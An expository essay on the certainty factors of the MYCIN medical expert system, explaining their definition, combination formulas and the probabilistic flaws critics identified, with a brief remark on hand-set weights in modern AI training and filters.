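# Why certainty factors were abandoned, and what that says about hand-set weights in AI safety

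## How MYCIN used certainty factors

A certainty factor (CF) is a number between −1 and 1 that an expert attaches to a rule to record how much the rule's evidence raises or lowers belief in its conclusion. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised the method at Stanford University in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections. Similar programs adopted it. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an article by Heckerman that is mostly about the method's flaws, describes it as the standard way of managing uncertainty in rule-based systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers later replaced it with belief networks, which are graphs of uncertain variables with conditional probabilities.

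### An adviser on antibiotics

MYCIN was an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), defines the term as an AI program that solves complex problems at an expert's level, works in a way people can follow, and takes in new knowledge easily. Such a program has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what specialists know about the field, in MYCIN's case mostly as if-then rules. The inference engine is general code that applies those rules to a particular case. MYCIN's builders kept the two separate, so correcting the medical knowledge usually meant editing a rule without changing the inference engine.

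MYCIN's developers had first planned a more modest program that would monitor hospital prescriptions and print warnings about unsuitable antibiotics. They soon saw that this would require a specialist's knowledge, and that a program with such knowledge might as well give the advice itself. Doctors seemed likely to benefit from that advice. Roberts and Visconti had followed 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital in 1972, and a panel reviewing the antibiotic decisions judged 13% rational and 66% clearly irrational. Among the patients who needed an antibiotic but were treated irrationally, more than 60% had received the wrong drug for their condition.

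To choose an antibiotic, a doctor has to judge whether the infection is significant, work out which organism is causing it, list the drugs likely to act against that organism, and pick one that suits the patient's age, allergies and kidney function. The laboratory can usually identify the organism, but this takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and a patient with infected blood may not be able to wait that long. So the doctor chooses a treatment based on early clues, such as the organism's shape and whether it grows without oxygen. MYCIN's first rules dealt with bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), and the group later added rules for meningitis.

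Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces parts of a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man whose blood culture had grown an unidentified rod-shaped organism. The doctor typed short answers to fifty or so questions. Asked where the organism had entered the body, the doctor answered the gut and added a 6 to show some doubt. MYCIN then listed four likely organisms, including *E. coli*. It did not have to settle on one to give useful advice, because gentamicin covers all four. It recommended 119 milligrams of the drug every eight hours for ten days.

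### One rule among five hundred

The knowledge behind that advice was stored in separate rules. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reports 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 36 is typical. It applies when an organism is gram-negative (a result on a standard dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen. In that case, there is "suggestive evidence", with a CF of 0.6, that the organism is bacteroides, a kind of bacterium common in the gut.

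When MYCIN printed its rules in English, it described a certainty factor (CF) of 0.4 as weakly suggestive evidence, 0.6 as suggestive, 0.8 and 0.9 as strongly suggestive, and 1 as definite. Some rules dealt with drugs. Rule 145 removed five antibiotics from the list, with a CF of 1, if the patient had meningitis. Rule 60 applied once the organism was known to be bacteroides, and it gave clindamycin 0.99, erythromycin 0.57 and tetracycline 0.28. It is not obvious what belief the figures in Rule 60 measured, since the rule's conclusion was a recommendation.

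MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule that could support a conclusion about identity and tested each rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, MYCIN treated it as a new goal and looked for rules that could settle it. When no rules could, it prompted the doctor for the answer. Because each rule gave only partial support for its conclusion, MYCIN could not stop at the first rule that succeeded, as a program whose rules are certain can. It had to run all the relevant rules and combine their contributions.

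MYCIN used rules mostly because of how the doctors on the project could describe their own work. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the 1984 book, recounts that it was useless to ask them for everything they knew. Talking through difficult patients went better. Each discussion gave the programmers a few individual inferences, which the doctors could then read back as rules and criticise. Anyone could add or change one rule without going through several hundred others. For uncertain rules, that convenience depends on modularity, the assumption that a rule's number holds whatever else is known and however its evidence was established.

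### Why the builders turned from probability

The MYCIN group first tried an existing method from probability theory for adding up evidence. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with infected blood have bacteroides. The prior probability of bacteroides, before any evidence about the individual patient, is 0.2. As odds, that is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Now suppose the infection began in the gut for 12 of the 20 bacteroides patients (60%) and for 8 of the other 80 (10%). The likelihood ratio of this finding is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, which means that the finding is six times more probable if the patient has bacteroides than if not. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds after the evidence:

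posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 equal a posterior probability of 0.6. Counting the patients gives the same answer, since 12 of the 20 whose infections began in the gut have bacteroides. The likelihood ratio measures how much a finding changes the odds, so the posterior probability also depends on the prior. In a hospital where the prior probability of bacteroides was only 1 in 100, the same finding with the same ratio would raise it to just under 6%.

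The calculation is harder to justify with a second finding. Suppose half the bacteroides patients have a high fever, compared with a quarter of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying again gives odds of 3 and a probability of 0.75. But this is only correct if the two findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once the doctor knows whether the patient has bacteroides, the fever provides no more information about where the infection began. If the second finding is recent abdominal surgery instead, the assumption looks doubtful, because surgery is one way for gut bacteria to reach the blood. The two findings then overlap, and multiplying by both ratios counts some of the evidence twice.

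A program can avoid the assumption by storing a probability for every combination of findings. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, and the program would need a probability for nearly every one under each disease. Nobody had the data to calculate them all. Published studies supplied some of MYCIN's numbers, such as those linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, but most came from doctors' judgement, and doctors would not have estimated a thousand probabilities for each organism.

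The Bayesian programs of the time made two simplifying assumptions, which earned their method the name "idiot Bayes". They assumed that the patient had exactly one disease from a complete list, and that all findings were conditionally independent given each disease. This cuts the thousand figures to ten. Heckerman says the assumptions made such programs practical to build but were often inaccurate. A patient can have two infections at once, and symptoms tend to come in clusters. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) lists several other groups working on medical diagnosis that, like MYCIN's builders, had left Bayes' theorem for other methods.

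*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the 1984 book's introduction to the subject, describes how the MYCIN group began with weights from 0 to 1, which they treated as probabilities at first but gradually stopped interpreting that way. Buchanan and two members of Shortliffe's thesis committee pressed for a formal account to replace the improvised arithmetic, and Shortliffe spent months reading statistics and the philosophy of science. That work led to certainty factors, which have a chapter in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (Shortliffe 1976), the book based on his dissertation.

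In January 1976 Shortliffe reconsidered probability in a long internal memo, which described the weaknesses of certainty factors (CFs) and argued for a version that would have used prior probabilities alongside them. The group never built it because they were short of time and the program was already performing well. Some of them also preferred to ask an expert for one number per rule rather than the two or more that the sounder method needed, which is understandable given that they had several hundred rules to fill in.

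### The combination formulas

A CF, like a likelihood ratio, represents a change in belief, not the probability of the conclusion. Heckerman notes in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013, first published in 1986) that this distinction has caused confusion. Shortliffe and Buchanan formally defined CFs in terms of prior and posterior probabilities, but the program itself used a few simple formulas.

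Parallel combination merges rules that have the same conclusion. If two such rules have CFs of x and y, the result is:

- x + y − xy, if both are positive
- x + y + xy, if both are negative
- (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)), if one is positive and the other negative

When two rules have positive CFs x and y, the first moves the total a fraction x of the way from 0 to 1, and the second moves it a fraction y of the remaining distance. Two rules at 0.6 give 0.84, a third raises the total to 0.936, and no number of them reaches 1. Two negative CFs combine the same way toward −1. The order of the rules makes no difference.

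Van Melle introduced the formula for mixed signs in about 1977 to fix a problem with the original method. Before then MYCIN kept one total for a hypothesis and another against it, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 would bring the total in favour to about 0.999. If one rule against the hypothesis then succeeded with a CF of 0.8, the result fell to 0.199, just low enough for the program to treat the hypothesis as unknown. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong inferences. The revised formula divides the 0.199 by 1 − 0.8, which gives 0.995. When the two sides are nearly equal the result stays low: 0.55 against −0.5 gives 0.1. The formula is undefined for a CF of 1 against a CF of −1 because it would divide by zero, which seems reasonable, since one rule has proved what the other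 has disproved.

Serial combination passes a CF along a chain in which one rule's conclusion is the next rule's evidence:

CF of the conclusion = CF of the rule × max(0, CF of the evidence)

A rule contributes zero when the program has reason to disbelieve the rule's evidence, because a rule about what follows from an alarm doesn't cover what follows from the absence of one. Heckerman illustrates both kinds of combination with an example about personality. Liking parties supports the conclusion that someone is an extrovert, with a CF of 0.8, and liking solo backpacking counts against it, with a CF of −0.5. Together they give 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Another rule leads from being an extrovert to doing social work, with a CF of 0.4, so the CF for social work is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

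Many rules have several conditions, each uncertain. The program takes the lowest of their CFs if "and" connects them, and the highest if "or" does. For example, a rule might conclude heart attack, with a CF of 0.9, from chest pain and shortness of breath. The patient grimaces, which supports chest pain at 0.7, and clutches his throat, which supports shortness of breath at 0.9. The program multiplies the lower figure, 0.7, by the rule's CF of 0.9, which gives heart attack a CF of 0.63.

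MYCIN's format required "and" as the main connective of a rule, so the builders encouraged experts to split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. The two versions are logically equivalent but can give different certainty factors. If each rule is worth 0.5 and all three conditions certainly hold, the single rule gives D a certainty factor of 0.5, while the three separate rules combine to give 0.875. The builders knew of the discrepancy and doubted that it would matter much.

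### Mr. Holmes and the burglar alarm

Heckerman puts the main formulas together in a story that also serves for the later criticisms. Mr. Holmes gets a telephone call from a neighbour, Dr. Watson, who reports the sound of a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so the call supports the alarm at only 0.5. Holmes then telephones Mrs. Gibbons, who sometimes drinks but is far more reliable, and her report is worth 0.9. A third rule leads from the alarm to a burglary, at 0.99. Parallel combination merges the two reports, and serial combination carries the result on to the burglary:

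alarm: 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

burglary: 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94

The CF of 0.94 reflects how much the two reports raise the odds of a burglary. It leaves out the prior, so it does not mean a 94% chance of a burglary. Later in the article, Heckerman assigns probabilities to the same story, with a prior of 1 in 10,000 for a burglary. On those figures, the reports multiply the odds by about 16, which corresponds to the CF of 0.94, but the probability of a burglary is still only about 1 in 600.

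AI developers today also set numbers by judgement, such as the weights on the criteria used to score a model's answers during training, or the score at which a filter blocks a request. Some of the faults that critics found in certainty factors came from the combination formulas, and a system that does not use those formulas need not have those faults. Others come with any hand-set number and could well recur.

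## What a certainty factor was supposed to mean

In 1975 Shortliffe and Buchanan defined the certainty factor (CF) by way of two other numbers. The measure of belief (MB) records how far a finding supports a hypothesis, and the measure of disbelief (MD) records how far it counts against it. Both run from 0 to 1, and both depend on the prior and posterior probability of the hypothesis:

- MB = (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior) if the finding raises the probability, and otherwise 0
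- MD = (prior − posterior) / prior if the finding lowers the probability, and otherwise 0
- CF = MB − MD

A single finding cannot both raise and lower the probability of a given hypothesis, so at least one of the two measures is zero. If the finding raises the probability, its CF is the share of the remaining doubt that it removes. In the earlier bacteroides example, the prior was 0.2, which left 0.8 of doubt. Learning that the infection began in the gut raised the probability to 0.6. That removed 0.4 of the 0.8, so the finding's CF is 0.5.

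Doctors could supply numbers on this scale more easily than probabilities. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* explains that most were not used to thinking in ratios of probabilities. They were more willing to decide whether a finding tended to prove or disprove a disease, and then to rate the strength of that evidence out of ten. Dividing the rating by ten gives the MB or the MD.

But the definition makes the CF depend on the prior, which the doctor never states. In the hospital where only 1 patient in 100 has bacteroides, the same finding has a CF of about 0.05, a tenth of what it was before. *Channels' Confirmation and Predictions' Confirmation*, a paper on measures of evidential support, contrasts the CF with a measure that does not depend on the prior. A rule written for one hospital would need a new number at another, even if the disease produced the same signs in both.

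### How the less probable hypothesis could rank first

MYCIN used certainty factors to decide which hypotheses to act on. Adams, who wrote *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that this could put them in the wrong order. Suppose the same evidence bears on two hypotheses. It raises one from 0.8 to 0.9 and the other from 0.2 to 0.8:

CF of the first = (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

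CF of the second = (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75

The hypothesis with a probability of 0.8 now ranks above the one with a probability of 0.9. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so it must be possible for both hypotheses to be true, but the reversal can also happen between hypotheses that rule each other out. If a finding raises the probability of one organism from 0.5 to 0.55 and that of another from 0.1 to 0.4, their CFs are 0.1 and 0.33.

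Adams noted that the problem disappears if all the priors are equal, and MYCIN's builders made a roughly similar argument. When there are many possible organisms and no information yet, each has a small prior, so its CF is close to its posterior probability and ranking by either gives much the same order. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and Shortliffe still thought this reasonable for the identity of an organism. They conceded that the program used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

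They also conceded that the ranking would have been hard to trust if MYCIN had needed a single best diagnosis rather than a group of candidates. That is a good defence of MYCIN, but it is little help to someone using the method in a program that has to choose one answer.

### Why the definition and the formula disagreed

Adams's example depends only on the definition of a CF. A different problem appears when a program combines two CFs, and a short calculation shows it.

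Take a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 and two conditionally independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so either finding alone brings the odds to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. By the 1975 definition each finding therefore has a CF of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444. Parallel combination gives:

0.444 + 0.444 − (0.444 × 0.444) = 0.691

A CF of 0.691 means the evidence has removed 69.1% of the original doubt of 0.9, which would make the posterior 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.691 = 0.72. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by 9 twice, from 1/9 to 9, and gives 0.90. The formula therefore leaves a 28% chance that the hypothesis is false, when it should be 10%.

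The error comes from assuming that the second finding removes the same share of doubt as the first. When it arrives, the probability is already 0.5, and a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it to 0.9. That removes 0.4 of the remaining 0.5, which is a CF of 0.8. The finding's CF is 0.8 instead of 0.444 only because another finding came before it. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), first written in the 1980s, gives a more extreme example. With a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood ratio of 99, a finding has a CF of about 0.5. A second finding of the same strength would have a CF of 0.98.

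When one finding supports the hypothesis and another counts against it, the definition gives a different probability depending on which finding is considered first. Heckerman takes a prior of 0.4 and two findings with CFs of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, it removes 70% of the doubt and raises the probability to 0.82, and the unfavourable one then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. A patient's chance of having a disease should not depend on which test result the doctor reads first. MYCIN's revised formula for mixed signs does give the same CF in both orders, 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, but under the definition that CF implies a posterior of 0.64, which matches neither result.

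Heckerman attributes the problem to a lack of symmetry in the definition. It measures favourable evidence as a fraction of the distance from the prior up to 1, and unfavourable evidence as a fraction of the distance down to 0. Any finding that moves the probability changes both distances, so the same CF then represents a different amount of evidence.

Shortliffe and Buchanan knew they had not derived their formulas from the definition. They offered the formulas as approximations and justified them by listing properties any sensible method should have, such as giving the same result whatever the order of the evidence. Adams later found that much of the arithmetic does follow from the definition, but only under independence assumptions so strict that experts could not choose their numbers freely. Van der Gaag also checked the model against its stated basis in probability theory and found that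 only parts of it agreed.

### Heckerman's repair

Heckerman gave up the definition of certainty factors but kept the list of desirable properties, treating them as axioms and asking which probabilistic quantities could satisfy them. The axioms require that the order of combining evidence not matter, that a CF of 0 leave belief unchanged, that equal and opposite CFs cancel, that 1 and −1 stand for proof and disproof, and that modularity hold.

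The solution is to work with odds, which Bayes' theorem multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each finding. On a logarithmic scale, each finding therefore adds a fixed amount. The order of the findings doesn't affect the total, which has no upper or lower limit. A final step rescales the total to the range from −1 to 1. Heckerman proved that every measure satisfying the axioms works this way, so each is a rescaling of the likelihood ratio.

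One choice of scale yields MYCIN's parallel combination exactly. Writing L for the likelihood ratio:

- CF = (L − 1) / L, if L is 1 or more
- CF = L − 1, if L is less than 1

The top line is equivalent to 1 − CF = 1/L. The old formula works because multiplying the two remainders, 1 − x and 1 − y, is then equivalent to multiplying the two likelihood ratios. In the Mr. Holmes story, Watson's call at 0.5 has a ratio of 2 and Mrs. Gibbons's report at 0.9 has a ratio of 10. Their product is 20, and (20 − 1) / 20 = 0.95, as before.

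Van Melle's formula for mixed signs is also exact on this reading. The CFs of 0.7 and −0.5 in Heckerman's example become likelihood ratios of 3.33 and 0.5. Their product is 1.67, which corresponds to a CF of 0.4. With a prior of 0.4, the posterior is 0.53 whichever finding comes first. The two findings with likelihood ratios of 9 now have CFs of 0.889 each. These combine to 0.988, which corresponds to a ratio of 81 and gives a posterior of 0.90, as Bayes' theorem requires.

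Expressed in probabilities, the repaired CF for supporting evidence is (posterior − prior) / (posterior × (1 − prior)). It differs from the 1975 version only by the extra posterior in the denominator. Geographers still use this form. In *Evaluating scale effects of topographic variables in landslide susceptibility models*, the prior is the overall frequency of landslides in the study area, 0.012, and the posterior is the frequency within one class of terrain. A class with a frequency of 0.05 would have a CF of 0.77. The researchers calculated both frequencies from maps, so they didn't need to ask an expert how strongly a steep slope suggests a landslide.

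The likelihood ratio shows how modest many of MYCIN's numbers were. Rule 36, which gave bacteroides a CF of 0.6, would mean that its evidence was 2.5 times as probable in patients with bacteroides as in patients without it. How probable that makes the disease depends on where the patient started:

| CF | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 1% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
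| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.7% | 29% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 38% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.8% | 56% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2% | 71% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 17% | 83% | 95% |

A hypothesis with a prior of 1% is still probably false after evidence with a CF of 0.95, even though that CF looks like near certainty. For strong evidence, the posterior is close to the CF only when the prior is near 50%.

The repair works only if the findings are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. It also works less well for serial combination. In his original paper, Heckerman concluded that MYCIN's serial formula has no probabilistic interpretation, because it leaves out what follows if the intermediate conclusion is false. For example, suppose that not being an extrovert counts against doing social work, with a CF of −0.4. Someone known only to like solo backpacking is less likely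 to be an extrovert, so belief that this person does social work should fall, by 0.2 on one of Heckerman's scales. MYCIN's formula returns 0. In his later article, however, he describes the serial formula as a close approximation to probability.

The axioms also leave the choice of scale open. Another of Heckerman's solutions is (L − 1) / (L + 1), which Richard Duda, a designer of the mineral-exploration program PROSPECTOR, had already noticed was similar to the CF. On that scale, 0.6 means a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 2.5, and two findings at 0.6 combine to 0.88 instead of MYCIN's 0.84. At the extreme of this family of scales, the combined figure is the larger of the two, so two findings at 0.6 still give 0.6. Shortliffe and Buchanan had worried that favourable CFs climbed towards 1 too quickly, and Heckerman suggests that they may have had a scale like this last one in mind. An expert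 who knows only that the number is a change in belief between −1 and 1 cannot tell which scale to use.

Heckerman got around this by asking a more exact question. The expert imagines that the hypothesis has a prior probability of one half, then gives its probability after the finding. An answer of 0.8 means a likelihood ratio of 4, and any of the scales can be calculated from that ratio. Nobody had asked MYCIN's doctors the question in that form, so his method shows what their numbers would have to mean for the formula to be right, but not that the doctors meant this. Researchers were still working on the subject in 1992, when Qiu and Dudeck's *Certainty factor theory* discussed the model's probabilistic interpretations and their problems.

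### A change in belief, used as a degree of belief

Adams's reversal still occurs after the repair. Evidence that raises one hypothesis from a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and a CF of 0.56, while evidence that raises another from 0.2 to 0.8 has a ratio of 16 and a CF of 0.94. The second hypothesis has the higher CF even though it is less probable. The CFs correctly measure change, since the evidence did far more for the second hypothesis, but it is a mistake to use them to decide which hypothesis is more probable.

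Horvitz and Heckerman argue that MYCIN's builders made a similar mistake when they collected the numbers. Early in the project they asked experts questions such as "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?", where E is the evidence and H the hypothesis. The answer to the first is a posterior probability, while the second sounds more like a question about a change in belief, though a busy doctor might well have answered both the same way. The program then combined all the answers as changes in belief.

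The damage is easiest to see with an irrelevant finding. Suppose half of all patients have some condition, and half of the patients with the finding have it too. A careful doctor asked how strongly to believe in the condition given the finding would answer 0.5, but the correct CF is 0 because the finding changes nothing. If the programmers enter 0.5 as the CF, two such findings combine to 0.75 and three to 0.875, because the prior is counted as evidence once for each finding.

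Shortliffe and Buchanan had encouraged the substitution. Their 1975 paper pointed out that experts are often willing to state posterior probabilities, and that these are close to CFs when the prior is small. Horvitz and Heckerman argue that if a rule's number is the posterior probability, and modularity keeps that number the same whatever else is known, then earlier evidence can make no difference to the posterior, and evidence in general could never change a belief. This is a little unfair to the 1975 paper, which offered the approximation only for small priors. But a program that accumulates evidence is meant to raise some hypotheses out of that range, and a few strong findings are enough to do it, so the approximation fails in the cases where the combined number matters most.

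Other programs had the same problem. INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, used "evoking strengths" from 0 to 5. A strength of 3 meant the disease was the most common cause of the finding, though not the overwhelming one, and 5 meant the finding was decisive. Its creators described the strengths as somewhat analogous to posterior probabilities, but the program added them up to score each disease, and adding makes sense only for changes in belief.

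A sound measure of change had existed since 1878, when the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and called it the "weight of evidence". Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good were among those who later arrived at it independently. But the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "degree of confirmation" both for the probability of a hypothesis and for the amount by which evidence raises it. Karl Popper pointed out the inconsistency, and Carnap apologised for it in the 1962 edition of his book. Horvitz and Heckerman think this history may have contributed to the later confusion in AI. Their guess is plausible, because Shortliffe had studied confirmation theory while developing the CF.

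At least one medical program of the period, the Glasgow Dyspepsia system, kept the two ideas separate. It advised on stomach complaints using weights of evidence, which it displayed to explain its reasoning. A doctor who wants to know why a program is considering an ulcer can reasonably ask how much each symptom contributed, but it is a mistake to treat the sum of those contributions as the chance of an ulcer.

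### Doubt about the rule itself

Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the group to say whether they were modelling how expert doctors think or how they ought to think. They replied that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could follow, and they set the numbers to whatever values that required.

Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledged in 1984 that a CF also included some measure of how "flaky" the rule was and some allowance for the costs of a wrong decision. A CF of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20% and the rule's author was fairly sure of that figure, or that the author suspected a connection but was only 20% certain of it. An author who was 90% sure that the strength was 0.5 had nowhere to record the 90%. The builders did not think this a great loss, because an author who could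 be that precise would usually have the prior and posterior probabilities too, and would not need a CF.

The two meanings require different totals when several rules are combined. Five rules at 0.2 combine to 0.67. If each rule describes a weak but well-established and independent effect, that total is right, since five likelihood ratios of 1.25 multiply to about 3. If all five are one doctor's hunches, they may all be wrong for the same reason, and the right total could be 0.

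In e-mails from February 1976, the group argued about what the numbers meant. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had worked out a scale in steps of 0.05 and was assigning CFs as low as 0.05 and 0.1. He had first adjusted the numbers on various rules to find a scale that worked with the program's formulas and cutoff. After that he assigned new numbers by the scale, and if the program performed badly, he looked for missing medical information instead of changing the numbers. William Clancey objected that nobody was sure how a rule at 0.05 would perform differently from one at 0.1. Jan Aikins doubted that exact definitions were desirable. She wrote that infectious disease experts on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's figures, and that defining the figures more rigorously would invite more disagreement. She preferred to treat a CF as a rough guide to how valid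 a rule might be.

Yu set fixed reference points and kept to them, which was more disciplined than simply picking numbers. But he had chosen those points to suit one set of formulas. This worried Buchanan, who accepted that the rules worked well but did not want Yu to depend on a combining method that the group hoped to improve soon.

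## Why rules could not be combined one at a time

The parallel combination formula merges two certainty factors without any information about how the two findings are related. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams worked out the conditions the findings must meet for the formula to be correct.

The derivation begins with the 1975 measure of belief (MB). The share of doubt that a favourable finding leaves is 1 − MB, and by Bayes' theorem this equals a ratio of two probabilities:

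1 − MB = probability of the finding if the hypothesis is false / probability of the finding overall

In the bacteroides example, the infection began in the gut for 10% of the patients without bacteroides and for 20% of all patients. The ratio is 0.5, so the MB is 0.5, as before.

With two favourable findings, the equation needs the probability of seeing both. If the findings are independent across all patients, the bottom of the fraction is the product of their separate probabilities. If they are also independent among patients without the disease, so is the top. The fraction then splits in two:

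1 − MB of both = (1 − MB of the first) × (1 − MB of the second)

Multiplying this out gives x + y − xy, which is MYCIN's formula. The derivation for two unfavourable findings is the same, except that they must be independent among patients who have the disease. A program that combines both kinds of finding therefore needs independence among all patients, among those with the disease, and among those without it.

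Independence among all patients is the hardest of these assumptions to believe. If a fever and a cough are both good evidence of influenza, they tend to occur together in the population, because people with influenza often have both. Adams noted that most people working on diagnosis assumed independence only within each disease group.

The extra assumption leaves experts little freedom in choosing their numbers. Adams took a disease with a prior of 1/11 and a first finding with an MB of 0.7. That finding raises the probability to 8/11, which is eight times the prior. If the findings are independent both overall and among patients with the disease, each multiplies the probability by a fixed amount. Since the probability cannot exceed 1, the second finding can multiply it by at most 11/8. By itself, the second finding could therefore raise the probability from 1/11 to at most 1/8. An expert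 who gives the first rule an MB of 0.7 can thus give the second at most 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). If the first finding proves the disease, the second must have an MB of 0.

Heckerman's repair no longer requires independence among all patients, only the two conditional assumptions. For a question with two possible answers, those assumptions are hard to meet, but they can hold.

### More than two hypotheses

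MYCIN's main question had many possible answers. An organism growing in a blood culture has exactly one identity, so the candidates are mutually exclusive, and a complete list of them is exhaustive. The repaired assumptions require findings to be conditionally independent given each hypothesis and given its negation. Johnson (1985) proved in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that, when these assumptions hold for more than two mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, at most one finding can change the probability of any particular hypothesis.

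The theorem settled an argument that had begun with PROSPECTOR, the mineral-exploration program. Its designers had made both independence assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation. In 1981, Pednault, Zucker and Muresan applied the assumptions to a longer list of hypotheses and concluded that no finding could change the probability of any of them. Clark Glymour gave a counterexample with three equally probable hypotheses and two findings. The first finding was irrelevant, like the toss of a coin, and the second occurred only when the first hypothesis was true. Both assumptions held, even though the second finding proved the first hypothesis.

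Glymour left open whether the original claim might hold if no finding could rule a hypothesis out. Johnson showed that it would not, by keeping the coin toss and giving the other finding a probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6 depending on the hypothesis. Johnson then built a case with four hypotheses in which both findings mattered, but the first affected only the first two hypotheses and the second affected only the other two. According to the theorem, two findings can never affect the same hypothesis.

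The proof is short. Writing out the independence assumptions for each of n hypotheses and adding them up gives:

(n − 2) × probability of both findings = (n − 2) × probability of the first × probability of the second

The equation requires nothing when there are two hypotheses, because both sides are zero. With three or more, n − 2 cancels, and the findings have to be independent overall, the assumption that caused Adams so much trouble. If two findings both bear on a hypothesis, they cannot be independent overall as well as independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. For example, if both were more common when the hypothesis was true, they would occur together more often than by chance.

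The weak point is the assumption that findings are independent when the hypothesis is false. "Not bacteroides" covers every other organism, and a finding that makes one of those organisms more likely also changes what other findings to expect. Johnson gives the example of a quantity measured by two instruments with independent errors. Suppose the quantity is a temperature. If we know it is exactly 20 degrees, one thermometer's reading gives no information about the other's. But if we know only that it is not 20, a reading of 35 on one thermometer makes a reading near 35 on the other very likely.

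An invented example shows the error this can cause. Three organisms are equally probable, and two findings each occur in 80% of patients with the first organism. The table shows how often each finding occurs with the other two organisms in two situations, assuming the findings are independent among patients with the same organism.

| | Finding 1: second organism | Finding 1: third organism | Finding 2: second organism | Finding 2: third organism | True posterior of the first organism | Posterior from the formula |
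|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings count against different rivals | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 61% |
| Findings count against the same rival | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 61% |

In both situations, each finding is 1.78 times as probable with the first organism as without it, so its CF is 0.44. The formula combines the two CFs into 0.68 and gives the same posterior in both situations. The correct posterior depends on which rivals each finding counts against, and a single CF cannot record that.

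Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from its airspeed, fuselage size and heat plume. These clues might well be independent of one another for any given type of plane. If so, a simple Bayesian program would handle them correctly, but parallel combination could not. So the formula MYCIN's builders preferred to "idiot Bayes" needed even stronger independence assumptions.

### Ten rules and one fact

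The combining formula can give the wrong total when findings are correlated, even with only two hypotheses. Ten rules with CFs of 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, which is correct if the ten findings are conditionally independent. If all ten rules depend on the same underlying fact, the second to tenth add nothing and the total should be 0.2, but the formula still gives 0.89.

*Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) illustrated this with the Chernobyl nuclear accident of that year. Someone hears on the radio that the accident may have killed several thousand people, and doubts it. Other stations, television and the newspapers then carry similar reports, and the story becomes more believable. A couple of days later, the listener learns that every report came from one wire-service story, which relied on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow.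 The listener's belief should then drop most of the way back.

Suppose three reports each have a certainty factor of 0.5. Their combined certainty factor is 0.875, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises a prior probability of 10% to 47%. If all three reports repeat the same evidence, the ratio should be only 2 and the probability 18%. Findings can also be negatively correlated, meaning they occur together less often than they would if they were independent. Heckerman notes that the formula then understates the evidence instead of overstating it.

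Henrion thought that most people manage this sort of reasoning without any technical vocabulary, while none of the well-known methods for expert systems could do it. Some supporters of non-probabilistic methods had presented this inability as a strength, because they believed their methods made no assumptions about dependence. Henrion replied that the combination formulas contain such assumptions anyway, even if the methods have no way to express them.

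*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* credits Mitch Model, who was considering CFs for another program, with pointing out a related problem. The combined CF quickly approaches 1 as rules are added, however small their individual CFs. Twenty-two rules with CFs of 0.1 are enough to bring the total above 0.9. MYCIN's builders considered damping the formula but never did, because the problem never became serious for infectious diseases. They also remarked that PROSPECTOR avoided it because likelihood ratios have no upper limit.

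Neither idea seems to help with correlated evidence. A CF of 0.89 and a likelihood ratio of 9.3 are the same total on different scales, and counting one fact ten times is equally wrong on both. Damping would shrink the total for ten findings whether they were correlated or independent.

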